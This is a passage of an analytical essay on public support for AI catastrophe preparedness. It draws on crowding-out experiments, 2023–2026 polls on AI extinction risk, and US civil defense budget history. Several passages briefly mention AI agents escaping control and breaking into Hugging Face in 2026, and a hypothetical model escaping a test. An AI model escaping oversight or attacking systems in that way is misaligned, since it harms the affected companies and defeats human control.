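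One result does not fit this explanation well. People who ticked a box saying recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who cared most about the environment. Agreeing that recycling matters is not an action, so it is hard to see why it would make anyone feel they had done enough. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about oneself leads to opposition, but the results were unclear. The effect seems real in this survey, but its cause is uncertain.

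A New Zealand study, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, 2022), used a different method and found a similar effect among owners of "lifestyle blocks," which are small rural properties. Some of the 1,846 respondents first read about how individuals could help the climate by saving energy and reducing waste (Landcare Research, *Crowding out*). This lowered their support for national climate policy, but was less likely to lower support for policies that protect native wildlife, such as pest control.

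This difference matters for AI because many preparedness measures serve several purposes. If crowding out mostly affects policies aimed at the problem people think is being solved, a promise by OpenAI to restrain its models could reduce support for an AI testing center but not for wastewater monitoring. A government might then find it easier to fund wastewater monitoring as a defense against pandemics than as a defense against AI. The disadvantage is that budgets would follow public concern about pandemics, even if the danger from AI was growing faster.

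### When crowding out doesn't happen

Some experiments find little or no crowding out. *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own environmentally friendly behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy seemed to impose its costs on individuals rather than industry.

This may help explain the reaction of Werfel's respondents. A carbon tax raises energy prices, and someone who already saves electricity may think it unfair to pay more. If so, part of the apparent crowding out is reluctance to contribute twice. An AI preparedness program funded by a fee on developers should provoke less of this reaction than one funded by income tax.

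How people understand an action may also affect their support for further measures. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting personal actions as steps toward the larger goal of limiting climate change. Someone who sees a low-energy light bulb as a first step, rather than as the solution, still has a reason to support the next step. An AI company could likewise describe its safety tests as one of several necessary protections, or as proof that it has the danger under control. Raimi's advice suggests that the second description would reduce support for public preparedness more, so companies that want less regulation have a reason to prefer it.

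Crowding out is therefore plausible, but the studies don't show that it is a general rule. It seems most likely when a promise covers the whole industry, addresses the same problem as the public program, and offers people a way to avoid a cost. AI preparedness only partly meets these conditions, because developers' promises address only some of the same problems as public preparedness, and the programs Congress is considering would cost the average household very little.

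### From survey answers to public spending

In all of these surveys, respondents could support a program without paying for it. Gilens and colleagues tried to make their questions more realistic by mentioning taxes and cuts to other programs, but they gave no dollar amount, and a vague warning about taxes is easier to accept than a $120 bill. They were able to compare survey answers with an actual vote in one case. About two weeks before California voted on Proposition 1E, its flood control measure, a statewide poll put support at 59.6 percent of voters who had an opinion. The measure received 64.3 percent. This is some evidence that polls on a specific measure shortly before a vote are reliable, but one case can't show that people who support preparedness in general would still support it in a real budget decision.

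The effects may also be short-lived. Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after people read the information. Some respondents will forget the figures about Katrina within weeks, but a budget needs support for years. A company's promise might influence public debate for longer because the company can keep repeating it. If so, reassurance from companies would reduce support for longer than information like the Katrina figures increases it, although nobody appears to have compared how long the two effects last.

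Opinions about AI may be easier to change than opinions about floods. Most people have some idea of what a flood does and what a levee is for, but fewer could explain what CAISSI does or how a government would shut down an AI system. Information might therefore have a larger but less stable effect at first on opinions about AI. The similarity between Republicans and Democrats in Bechtel and Mannino's survey may not carry over to AI, because no president had told their respondents that floods were a hoax.

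### An experiment on AI restraint and deterrence

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied people's beliefs about AI companies' safety commitments, or about deterrence between states over AI, and measured their support for public spending on preparedness. The studies of packaging and carbon taxes are the closest substitutes for evidence on restraint. They provide no evidence on deterrence because they don't involve threats of retaliation.

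A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to run. Every respondent would read the same short description of how an AI catastrophe might happen. Researchers would then divide them at random into four groups:

- One group would read nothing more.
- One would read that a single leading company had promised to delay dangerous models.
- One would read that all major developers had made the same promise.
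- One would read that a company had halted training because its own model had escaped a test.

Comparing a single company with the whole industry would test whether Malhotra and colleagues' result applies to AI. The group that read about the halted training would show whether restraint can increase support by making the danger seem more real. Separately, half of each group would read that rival governments were threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, which would provide the missing evidence on deterrence.

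Researchers need roughly 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference when about half the public supports a program. That total is about twice the size of Gilens and colleagues' 2021 survey and half the size of Werfel's. The comparison for deterrence would be more precise because it would have 3,200 people on each side.

The main question should describe a specific program and state its cost. Researchers could randomly set that cost at $1, $10 or $100 per household each year to see how quickly support falls as it rises. They should ask separately about testing AI models, keeping offline hospital records, monitoring wastewater and compensating victims, because a promise by developers might reduce support for only some of these. They could also ask about earthquake preparedness as a check. If the promise also reduced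 support for that, it would have made people less willing to spend on disaster preparedness in general.

Surveys should also ask respondents to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and how much of that risk they think restraint or deterrence would remove. Researchers could then check whether people reduce their support by a reasonable amount. According to the substitution formula, someone who comes to believe that restraint has halved the risk should be willing to pay about half as much for a program that limits the damage. If she rejects the program at any price, she is treating partial protection as complete. Since people hardly responded to the price of the dam in Bechtel and Mannino's study, many may adjust their support by far too little or far too much.

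The researchers could make the answers more meaningful by giving each respondent $10 and letting them donate part of it to a group that helps hospitals recover from cyberattacks. A donation costs the respondent money, but it differs from a tax because taxpayers know that everyone else will pay too. A second survey a month later, with no reminder of the first text, would show how much of the effect lasted.

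## Opinion polls on catastrophic AI risk

Ordinary opinion polls ask about AI itself, so readers don't have to guess how well findings about levees or plastic packaging apply to it. However, these polls don't test what changes people's minds. Pollsters also use similar-sounding questions to measure four different things: whether people believe an AI catastrophe is possible, whether they worry about it, whether they think the government should act, and whether they would put such action ahead of other uses of money. Only the last comes close to measuring willingness to pay for preparedness.

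### How far the answers differed in 2023

The research group Rethink Priorities asked the same 2,444 American adults several of these questions in April 2023. Only 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 percent thought so within fifty years. The polling company YouGov had recently asked a similar question without a time limit, and 44 percent of its respondents called extinction very or somewhat likely. Some of them may have been thinking of the distant future, which has little bearing on a government's budget for next year.

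Answers about worry varied just as much. When YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, 46 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities suspected that some of these people were rating how likely extinction was, others how bad it would be, and others how anxious they felt. It therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. About 72 percent worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot.

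Most people wanted the government to act anyway. In the same survey, 70 percent favored a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. In another survey that year, 59 percent agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

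But AI came last when people compared it with other dangers. Only 4 percent of the April respondents picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42 percent for nuclear war and 8 percent for a pandemic. A survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019 produced a similar ranking of 15 global risks. AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest average likelihood, at 45 percent, while cyberattacks had the second-highest, at 68 percent. Only climate change got a lower rating than AI for impact.

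People can consistently call AI a global priority and rank it last, because agreeing with the CAIS statement doesn't require them to give anything up. The ranking is therefore more useful than the 59 percent agreement with the statement to a government deciding whether to fund a testing center or a flood barrier.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves," and 9 percent of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities omitted that phrase and offered more answer options, and 48 percent expected more good than harm.

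### Why some people disagreed

About a quarter of Americans disagreed with the CAIS statement. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, then sorted the dissenters' reasons in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

Dissenters most often said that other problems mattered more (36 percent), and many of them mentioned climate change. Younger dissenters gave this reason more often (43 percent) than older ones (28 percent). About 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction, although some of them feared other harms from it. Another 22 percent thought the danger was too far off to matter yet. Fewer believed that people would always control AI (9 percent), pointed to its benefits (9 percent) or thought it incapable of such harm (5 percent). Only 3 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction.

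Many of the people who disagreed objected to the statement's comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Someone with that view could still support a $20 million testing center, so opposition to modest preparedness is probably lower than the share who disagreed.

The belief that AI was not yet dangerous has held up worst. One respondent in 2023 couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably, and three years later AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Even in 2023, this belief was a weak reason to delay preparedness, because preparedness takes a long time to build. The view is still understandable, and advocates don't answer it by talking only about how bad a catastrophe would be.

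### Belief, worry and support for action in autumn 2026

Polls from the months after the Hugging Face breach show a similar spread. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13 to 15, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports the AP-NORC polling center's survey of 2,140 adults on September 24 to 28. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on September 30. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults on October 9 to 13, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reprints ABC's account. The last figure in the table comes from the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, discussed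 it a week after the midterms.

| Measure | Answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | Blaze Media |
| Belief | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Worry | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Action | Support independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
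| Action | Very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% | Labow |
| Action | The federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | About 67% | The Pulse of NH |
| Action | Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48% | Blaze Media |
| Priority | AI drove the respondent's vote | 1% | Mills |

The two figures for belief conflict less than they seem to. In the Public First poll, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and 20 percent saw a significant risk, for a total of 37 percent, close to ABC's 33 percent. The other 26 percent saw a moderate risk, which could mean a 1 percent chance to one person and a 20 percent chance to another. If everything else in the formula for the value of preparedness is the same, the second person should be willing to pay twenty times as much as the first.

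Support for a pause was far lower than support for safety standards. About 31 percent wanted development to continue, and 22 percent didn't know. Companies would bear most of the cost of meeting standards, whereas a pause would also delay things respondents may want for themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants to slow AI development without stopping it and is optimistic about the scientific advances it could bring. The trade-off in these questions is slower progress, and someone who would accept that might still refuse a tax.

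None of the questions about government action reported by AP-NORC and ABC mentions a tax, a sum of money or a cut to another program. AP-NORC's respondents could also call every goal important. About as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, and roughly half wanted it to promote innovation, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These answers don't show how many people would pay $1 a year for preparedness, or the roughly $120 a year that Shulman and Thornley's plan would cost.

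Keeping AI under human control is also mostly prevention, so a voter could call it extremely important and still think that funding preparedness means giving up on prevention.

### Trust in companies, parties and the government

The belief that AI developers will restrain themselves can reduce support for preparedness only among people who hold it, and many Americans don't. About six in ten lack confidence that AI companies will develop and use the technology responsibly, according to Pew Research Center figures in HotNews.ro's *Americanii nu l-au respins doar pe Trump, ci și pe miliardarii tech*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer split in a June 2025 survey of five countries, where 42 percent of the public think developers don't have people's interests and safety in mind and 33 percent think they do.

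ABC's poll began about ten days after several technology leaders met the president at the White House, where he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Two-thirds of respondents still said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 22 percent said it was doing about the right amount. The pledge evidently didn't satisfy most people, though some respondents had probably never heard of it. It may have reduced the demand for regulation somewhat, but ABC's account gives no earlier result for the same question, so the poll can't show whether it did.

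Distrust of AI companies doesn't necessarily lead to support for public spending, because many people distrust the government too. Pew found that 67 percent had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and ABC found that 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI. Voters who doubt that the government can regulate AI companies sensibly may also doubt that it can run a good testing center, though they might trust their local hospital with a grant for backups.

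The partisan gap varies with the question. In ABC's poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Public First grouped people by their 2024 vote and found a narrower gap. On each side 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 26 percent on the left and 17 percent on the right saw a significant risk. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that human control should be a priority. Although the president has called the warnings a hoax, 54 percent of Republicans told ABC that the government wasn't regulating AI enough, so a bipartisan program has a better basis than the extinction figures suggest.

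### Before and after the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face breach in July was a possible focusing event, but the polls give only a rough idea of its effect on opinion. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned.

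Liberals could have changed their minds at any time in those three years, so the comparison can't show how much of the change the breach caused. It does suggest that frightening incidents don't alarm everyone, since conservatives read about the same agents and were about as concerned as they had been in 2023. Perhaps conservatives followed the president's view, or perhaps liberals became more suspicious of AI because he was friendly to AI companies.

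The share of Americans most convinced that AI will destroy humanity may not have grown much. YouGov found in 2023 that 17 percent of Americans thought AI was "very likely" to cause extinction, and 17 percent told Public First in 2026 that it would "almost certainly" destroy humanity. "Almost certainly" is the stronger phrase, so the share probably rose somewhat, but the two pollsters offered different answer options.

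Opposition to data centers rose much faster, from 49 percent early in 2026 to 61 percent that summer, according to Annenberg polling cited in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Local critics complain about noise, water use, utility bills and property values, which have little to do with the risk of an AI agent escaping human control.

The timing of the polls is another problem. Public First was polling just as current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone, and a day after Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace. Its results may therefore reflect a week of alarming headlines as much as the breach in July. If nothing else goes wrong, fear of AI could fade, as support for disaster prevention did when the pandemic receded.

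### AI in the midterm vote

NBC's exit poll seems to show that AI mattered a great deal to voters in November. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Lau and colleagues say the question covered both AI and data centers, and they think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy.

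Buchanan's figure of 1 percent suggests less concern, most likely because his question was asked differently. He called AI "literally the bottom option," which suggests that his respondents chose what drove their vote from a list. NBC's respondents could call both data centers and the price of gas major factors. The same voter could give both answers if she cares about AI but cares more about several other things.

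The difference matters for a budget because programs compete for money. A politician who reads the 56 percent as a mandate may expect voters to reward spending on AI preparedness, though the 1 percent gives little reason to expect this. But Buchanan also said that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. They wanted action against the industry even though it hadn't decided their vote.

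Direct votes gave a clearer result than polls, with opponents of development winning 40 of 41 local contests over data centers, according to Mills. These votes are stronger evidence of people's preferences than survey answers, because a town that refuses a data center gives up any jobs and tax revenue it would have brought. But the preferences they reveal are for quieter nights and lower electricity bills, and they provide very little evidence about views on catastrophe.

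PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centers. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had once said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development," announced a halt to new permits during the campaign but still lost. Politicians now have a strong reason to take visible action on AI. The cheapest such action is a limit on data centers, which would neither fund CAISSI nor improve hospital networks.

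### Everyday harms or extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should stop trying to frighten the public with extinction, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Losing a job or watching a child grow attached to a chatbot is much easier to imagine. They also note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

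An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans aimed to find out which messages about AI would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. It used 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

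This method ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show whether a low-ranked message works. Existential risk could rank last and still persuade a large minority to act. Each theme has only three messages, so one badly written message can pull down the theme's average, as happened with mental health. According to the paper, nobody has tested its psychological explanations on AI directly. Respondents who say a message would make them sign a petition also might not sign one.

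The 2026 polls support the ranking. In ABC's poll, 65 percent of respondents saw a high risk of widespread job losses, while 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities similarly found in 2023 that a general expectation of harm from AI predicted daily worry better than a belief in extinction did. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing his own job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

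The same polls suggest that people also care about catastrophic risk. AP-NORC's respondents were about as likely to want AI kept under human control as to want workers protected. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months before the Hugging Face breach, when no AI system was known to have escaped and attacked a company. They attribute the influence of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, partly to many viewers' memories of bombed cities. Their reasoning implies that events like the breach should make an AI catastrophe easier to picture.

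Their plan also depends on concern about everyday harms leading to protection against larger ones. A scandal over chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to mandatory safety tests, outside audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, and the politics of data centers suggests they are right to worry. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes opposition to data centers and fear of extinction as "two distinct channels." Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks data centers stand for a wider fear of losing jobs and livelihoods. Even if he is right, people who fear for their jobs may ask for retraining or unemployment pay. In addition, most of the plan's measures are prevention, and only the tests would count as preparedness.

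The choice between jobs and extinction leaves out the dangers that preparedness handles best. In ABC's poll, 73 percent of people, including majorities in every partisan group, rated the risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems as high, more than for any other risk. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interpreted his university's results as showing that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. In the message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction did modestly overall but appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so they could help win Republican votes for wastewater monitoring. A campaign for offline hospital records could cite the hacking risk that most voters already see as high, without having to persuade anyone that humanity might die out.

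## Civil defense budgets and the belief in nuclear deterrence

Budgets show what a government will give up for preparedness, which opinion polls can't. The longest record comes from American civil defense, the program for helping civilians survive a nuclear attack with shelters, evacuation plans, sirens and stored supplies. The country also relied on nuclear deterrence throughout the Cold War, so the record is a good place to look for signs that belief in deterrence crowded out spending on preparedness. That belief helps explain why presidents stopped asking for much money after the mid-1960s, but not why Congress turned down their earlier requests.

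### Truman's requests

President Truman set up a federal civil defense agency during the Korean War, when officials feared that the fighting was a diversion before a Soviet attack on Europe or even the United States. The agency asked for $403 million for fiscal 1951, including $250 million to start on shelters, and Congress gave it $31.8 million. On June 21, 1951, Truman requested $535 million for fiscal 1952, and Congress granted about $75 million. In his letter to the House (Truman Library, 1951), he conceded that nothing could fully protect cities from atomic bombs, but he saw civil defense as a complement to military strength and argued that the country's defenses would be out of balance if it built up its armed forces and did nothing to limit civilian deaths.

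The table shows selected years. The figures through fiscal 1980 come mainly from the table in Yoshpe's *Our Missing Shield* (1981), a history written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

| Fiscal year | President | Requested ($ million) | Granted ($ million) | Granted, in 1977 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Truman | 403.0 | 31.8 | 99 |
| 1952 | Truman | 535.0 | 75.3 | 227 |
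| 1953 | Truman | 600.0 | 43.0 | 129 |
| 1957 | Eisenhower | 123.2 | 93.6 | 243 |
| 1959 | Eisenhower | 74.1 | 43.0 | 106 |
| 1962 | Kennedy | 207.6 | 257.2 | 580 |
| 1963 | Kennedy | 756.9 | 128.0 | 285 |
| 1965 | Johnson | 358.0 | 105.2 | 219 |
| 1969 | Johnson | 77.3 | 60.5 | 111 |
| 1971 | Nixon | 73.8 | 73.5 | 110 |
| 1977 | Ford | 76.0 | 87.5 | 87 |
| 1980 | Carter | 108.6 | 100.0 | 80 |
| 1983 | Reagan | 252.0 | 147.8 | about 95 |
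| 1986 | Reagan | 119.1 | 128.8 | about 75 |

The 1962 grant is larger than the request because it includes $49.6 million transferred from an older agency. The 1986 grant is the amount FEMA committed to spend. The conversions for the 1980s are approximate. The 1962 peak was roughly $3 billion in today's money.

Truman requested about $1.5 billion for civil defense over three years and received a tenth of it. *American Civil Defense 1945-1984* (Blanchard, 1985) gives several reasons. By March 1951, when the civil defense agency first went before the appropriations committees, the front in Korea was stabilizing and the fear in Washington had faded. The committees also thought that states, cities and families should be responsible for shelters and stockpiles. Clarence Cannon, who ran House appropriations, greeted the $535 million request "with a hoot," according to Time's *Bomb Shelters Away*.

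The agency also argued its case badly. When the committee asked how it had arrived at $250 million for shelters, an official replied that the job was enormous and this seemed a good first start. Nobody could say what the money would buy or how many lives it would save, yet the agency asked for the same sum in each of the next two years. Its director, Millard Caldwell, had also said offhand that a complete system would cost $300 billion. He had no plan to build one, but opponents treated that figure as the price of a merely adequate system, which made spending a few million dollars seem wasteful.

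### Eisenhower and the Gaither report

Hydrogen bombs soon made the agency's plans obsolete. The device the United States tested in 1952 had a blast radius of about 10 miles, compared with 2.8 miles for the improved atomic bombs of 1950. Val Peterson, Eisenhower's civil defense director, concluded that cities were doomed and that people would have to leave them before an attack. But a test in March 1954 contaminated about 7,000 square miles with radioactive fallout, and fallout like that would have caught evacuees in the open. One plan called for trenches along the highways, covered with tarpaper to keep the fallout out. The government did not tell the public how far fallout could spread until February 1955, and Peterson complained that the secrecy caused confusion.

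His agency eventually changed its mind and proposed a $32 billion shelter system. In April 1957 Eisenhower appointed a panel of outside experts, the Gaither committee, to study the idea. The committee reported that November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. It gave priority to stronger missile and bomber forces, but warned that these would not be enough while the population remained so exposed. It recommended spending $25 billion over several years on fallout shelters, which it thought would cut casualties by nearly half. It found no other defense likely to save more lives for the money.

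Eisenhower rejected the Gaither proposal. He wanted balanced budgets and was trying to ease tensions with Moscow, and he presumably knew that Congress would resist. His defense policy was massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with overwhelming nuclear force, and many officers thought shelters showed a "Maginot Line" mentality, after the fortifications that failed to save France in 1940. He merged the civil defense agency with another agency and issued a national plan for states and cities to create shelters with advice from Washington. Congress gave the program $43 million for fiscal 1959. The Gaither proposal would have cost almost 600 times as much in total.

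### Kennedy's shelter program

President Kennedy asked for civil defense money while openly accepting deterrence. On May 25, 1961, he told Congress that civil defense could not deter an attack, and that a country able to retaliate did not need it for that purpose. But he argued that deterrence assumed rational leaders, and that history offered plenty of examples of miscalculation, accident and irrational attack. He therefore called civil defense "insurance," which the country would never forgive itself for going without if the worst happened.

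Two months later, during a crisis over Berlin, Kennedy requested $207.6 million. Congress approved the full amount, the first time it had done so since the program began. The plan was also cheaper and more specific than earlier ones. Surveyors would look for places in existing buildings that could protect people from fallout, and the government would mark these and stock them with food and water instead of digging new shelters. By November 1963 the surveyors had found 110 million spaces, more than twice as many as anyone expected. Owners had approved 70 million for use, and 14 million had supplies.

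The political support lasted about a year. Kennedy asked for $695 million for fiscal 1963, and later for another $61.9 million. Much of this was for a new program that would pay schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions to include public shelters in their buildings. Congress granted $128 million, none of it for the new program. The Berlin crisis had passed, and Kennedy himself had become less enthusiastic after an alarming national argument about backyard shelters. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the money, thought shelters were useless. He liked to repeat what the mayor of Hamburg had told him after the Second World War, that the best place to be during a bombing was outdoors. He also believed that corner drugstores already gave America an excellent stockpile of medical supplies.

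The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived the program for a while. Members of a House subcommittee were skeptical of the shelter payments when hearings began but supported them by the end, and the full House passed the bill in September 1963. But Thomas said, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period," and a month later his subcommittee cut the year's request from $346.9 million to $87.8 million. The final grant was $111.6 million.

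The bill then died in the Senate. In March 1964, Senator Henry Jackson would not go ahead without clear evidence that President Johnson wanted it. Stewart Pittman, the civil defense director, had persuaded Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to send the White House a note for Johnson to sign. Pittman telephoned Johnson's aide McGeorge Bundy from outside the hearing room, but Bundy seemed unsure that McNamara had meant it and promised to call back. He didn't, and Jackson shelved the bill. Over the next few years, the administration's civil defense funding requests fell from $358 million to $77.3 million.

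### Assured destruction

During those years American officials increasingly accepted the doctrine of assured destruction. A country is capable of assured destruction if it can absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. If both sides can do this, neither can gain by striking first. Safety then depends on both populations remaining exposed, because a side that could protect its people might be tempted to attack. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their missile defenses. Several negotiators later said that both sides had implicitly accepted this logic.

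The doctrine of nuclear deterrence supplied three arguments against shelters. The first was that shelters are unnecessary if deterrence works, because there will be no attack. The second was that they are useless if it fails, because nobody can survive a full-scale nuclear war. The third was that effective shelters would be dangerous, because leaders might think they could win a nuclear war.

Someone who believes that shelters are needless if deterrence works and useless if it fails has no reason to spend anything on them. But the claim that shelters are useless is hard to reconcile with the fear that they might encourage a war. If shelters saved nobody, leaders would have no rational reason to feel more confident about going to war, although they might overestimate how well the shelters work.

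The evidence also suggested that civil defense was useful. Blanchard, a FEMA planner, writes that every government study he reviewed found that it could save tens of millions of lives. Even the existing program could save some lives. In 1979 its director, Bardyl Tirana, estimated that a large-scale attack would kill about 140 million Americans, and that thirty years of civil defense might add 6 to 8 million survivors, mostly because people had learned how to protect themselves from fallout.

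At 7 million additional survivors, the middle of that range, the program was cheap. Yoshpe's figures for fiscal 1951 to 1980 add up to about $4.7 billion in 1977 dollars, or roughly $25 billion today, which is about $3,600 for each additional survivor if the war happens. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending was worth its cost as long as the chance of such a war over those thirty years was at least about 4 in 10,000. Tirana ran the agency and had a reason to estimate generously, but his estimate could be far too high without changing this conclusion much.

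The same numbers make the destabilization argument harder to dismiss. Saving 7 million people out of 140 million reduces expected deaths by 5 percent. If the program also made war about 5 percent more likely, for example by raising the chance from 1 percent to 1.05 percent, the benefit would disappear. Marking a few basements as shelters probably didn't influence anyone in Moscow or Washington even that much, but nobody could measure the effect. The worry is more serious for a program that might protect most of the population.

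Defenders of civil defense could also answer the claim that shelters are needless with Kennedy's argument that they are insurance in case deterrence fails. But as Blanchard points out, this argument doesn't establish how much to spend, and officials used it to justify both Kennedy's budget and the much smaller ones of the 1970s.

By 1975 the Pentagon also wanted civil defense as leverage in a nuclear crisis. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger argued that if Soviet leaders evacuated their cities during a crisis, the United States should be able to do the same to resist intimidation. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* (1985) cited estimates that up to 90 percent of Soviet citizens would survive a massive attack, compared with under 40 percent of Americans, and said that such a gap could embolden Moscow. But Heritage was campaigning for the program, and the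 Soviet estimates assumed that an enormous evacuation would work. Treating civil defense as leverage also abandons Kennedy's more modest position, and critics can reasonably ask whether it makes officials more willing to enter a nuclear crisis.

The most politically appealing argument for civil defense was that it also helps in floods and tornadoes. Patrick Roberts counts preparation for natural disasters among its real achievements. But local officials dealt with floods regularly, so they spent the money on floods rather than on preparing for nuclear attack. In the mid-1970s the White House budget office cited this spending as a reason to cut the program, arguing that peacetime disasters were a state and local responsibility. A decade later, the General Accounting Office report *FEMA's Management Controls Need Strengthening* (1987) found that civil defense money still went primarily to planning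 for natural and technological disasters, although the law required attack preparedness to come first.

### From Nixon's low point to the end of Reagan's buildup

In 1969 President Nixon ordered a study of how to reduce American casualties if deterrence failed. The next year his administration requested $73.8 million for civil defense, the lowest request up to that time. Officials considered several more ambitious programs in the study, but Nixon adopted none of them and instead emphasized plans that would serve for both war and natural disasters. Spending stayed near $80 million a year while inflation reduced its value, and the government stopped stocking shelters.

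In the late 1970s, officials became less confident in assured destruction and more worried about Soviet civil defense. In 1978 President Carter directed that American civil defense be treated as part of the strategic balance and that it strengthen deterrence. The appropriation for fiscal 1980 was nevertheless the lowest yet, adjusted for inflation.

President Reagan seemed likely to change this when, in 1982, he approved a seven-year, $4.2 billion plan intended to double the number of Americans who would survive a nuclear war, mainly by evacuating cities during a crisis. But the $252 million he requested for the first year was far less than the equivalent of $920 million that Kennedy's program had cost, according to Time's *Dig a Hole*.

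Opponents called the plan preparation for fighting a nuclear war. The House Appropriations Committee objected that the evacuation would not work. Congress granted $147.8 million for fiscal 1983 and $169 million for fiscal 1984. The figure for fiscal 1985 was $181.4 million, according to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Use of Civil Defense Funds* (Ferber, 1985). After three of the seven years, the program had received 12 percent of the $4.2 billion.

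For fiscal 1986, FEMA asked for about $285 million. The White House offered $119.1 million and told the agency to "terminate the buildup in civil defense," according to United Feature Syndicate's *Civil defense falls to budget axing* (1985). *Proposed 40% Reduction in Civil Defense Budget*, a letter in the Los Angeles Times from a vice president of the American Civil Defense Association, said the government would stop finding and stocking shelters, and would end research and the protection of industry.

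Reagan had not embraced assured destruction, since he was promoting a system to shoot down Soviet missiles and complained in that year's State of the Union address that Americans had almost no civil defense. The order also came just before arms talks with the Soviet foreign minister, an odd time to give up a program that its supporters valued for bargaining. The syndicated column blamed budget austerity, which is consistent with figures in a House hearing, *HUD Appropriations FY 1986* (1985). FEMA's request for all its operating programs fell by 24 percent. Civil defense fell by 34 percent, more than the total, but it was not the only target. In 1987 the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 259* (1987) still declared it national policy to have a civil defense capability.

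### What the public wanted

Summarizing decades of surveys, Yoshpe reports that the vast majority of Americans favored an adequate civil defense program, and that people overestimated how much the government was already doing. This misconception may have reduced the pressure to fund civil defense, because someone who thinks the country already has a good shelter system has no reason to demand one.

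The surveys also found many reasons for apathy. Some people felt that nothing would help, some didn't want to think about nuclear war, and some didn't see it as a real threat. Others expected the armed forces to deter the Soviet Union or stop its missiles. This last answer is direct evidence of crowding out among the public, but Yoshpe doesn't say how common it was.

By the 1980s opinion looked more divided. Heritage claimed that polls consistently showed strong grassroots support, while the syndicated column cited a 1982 survey in which nearly half of respondents called civil defense spending a waste of money. These results may conflict less than they seem to, since people can want protection and still think the government's evacuation plan is foolish.

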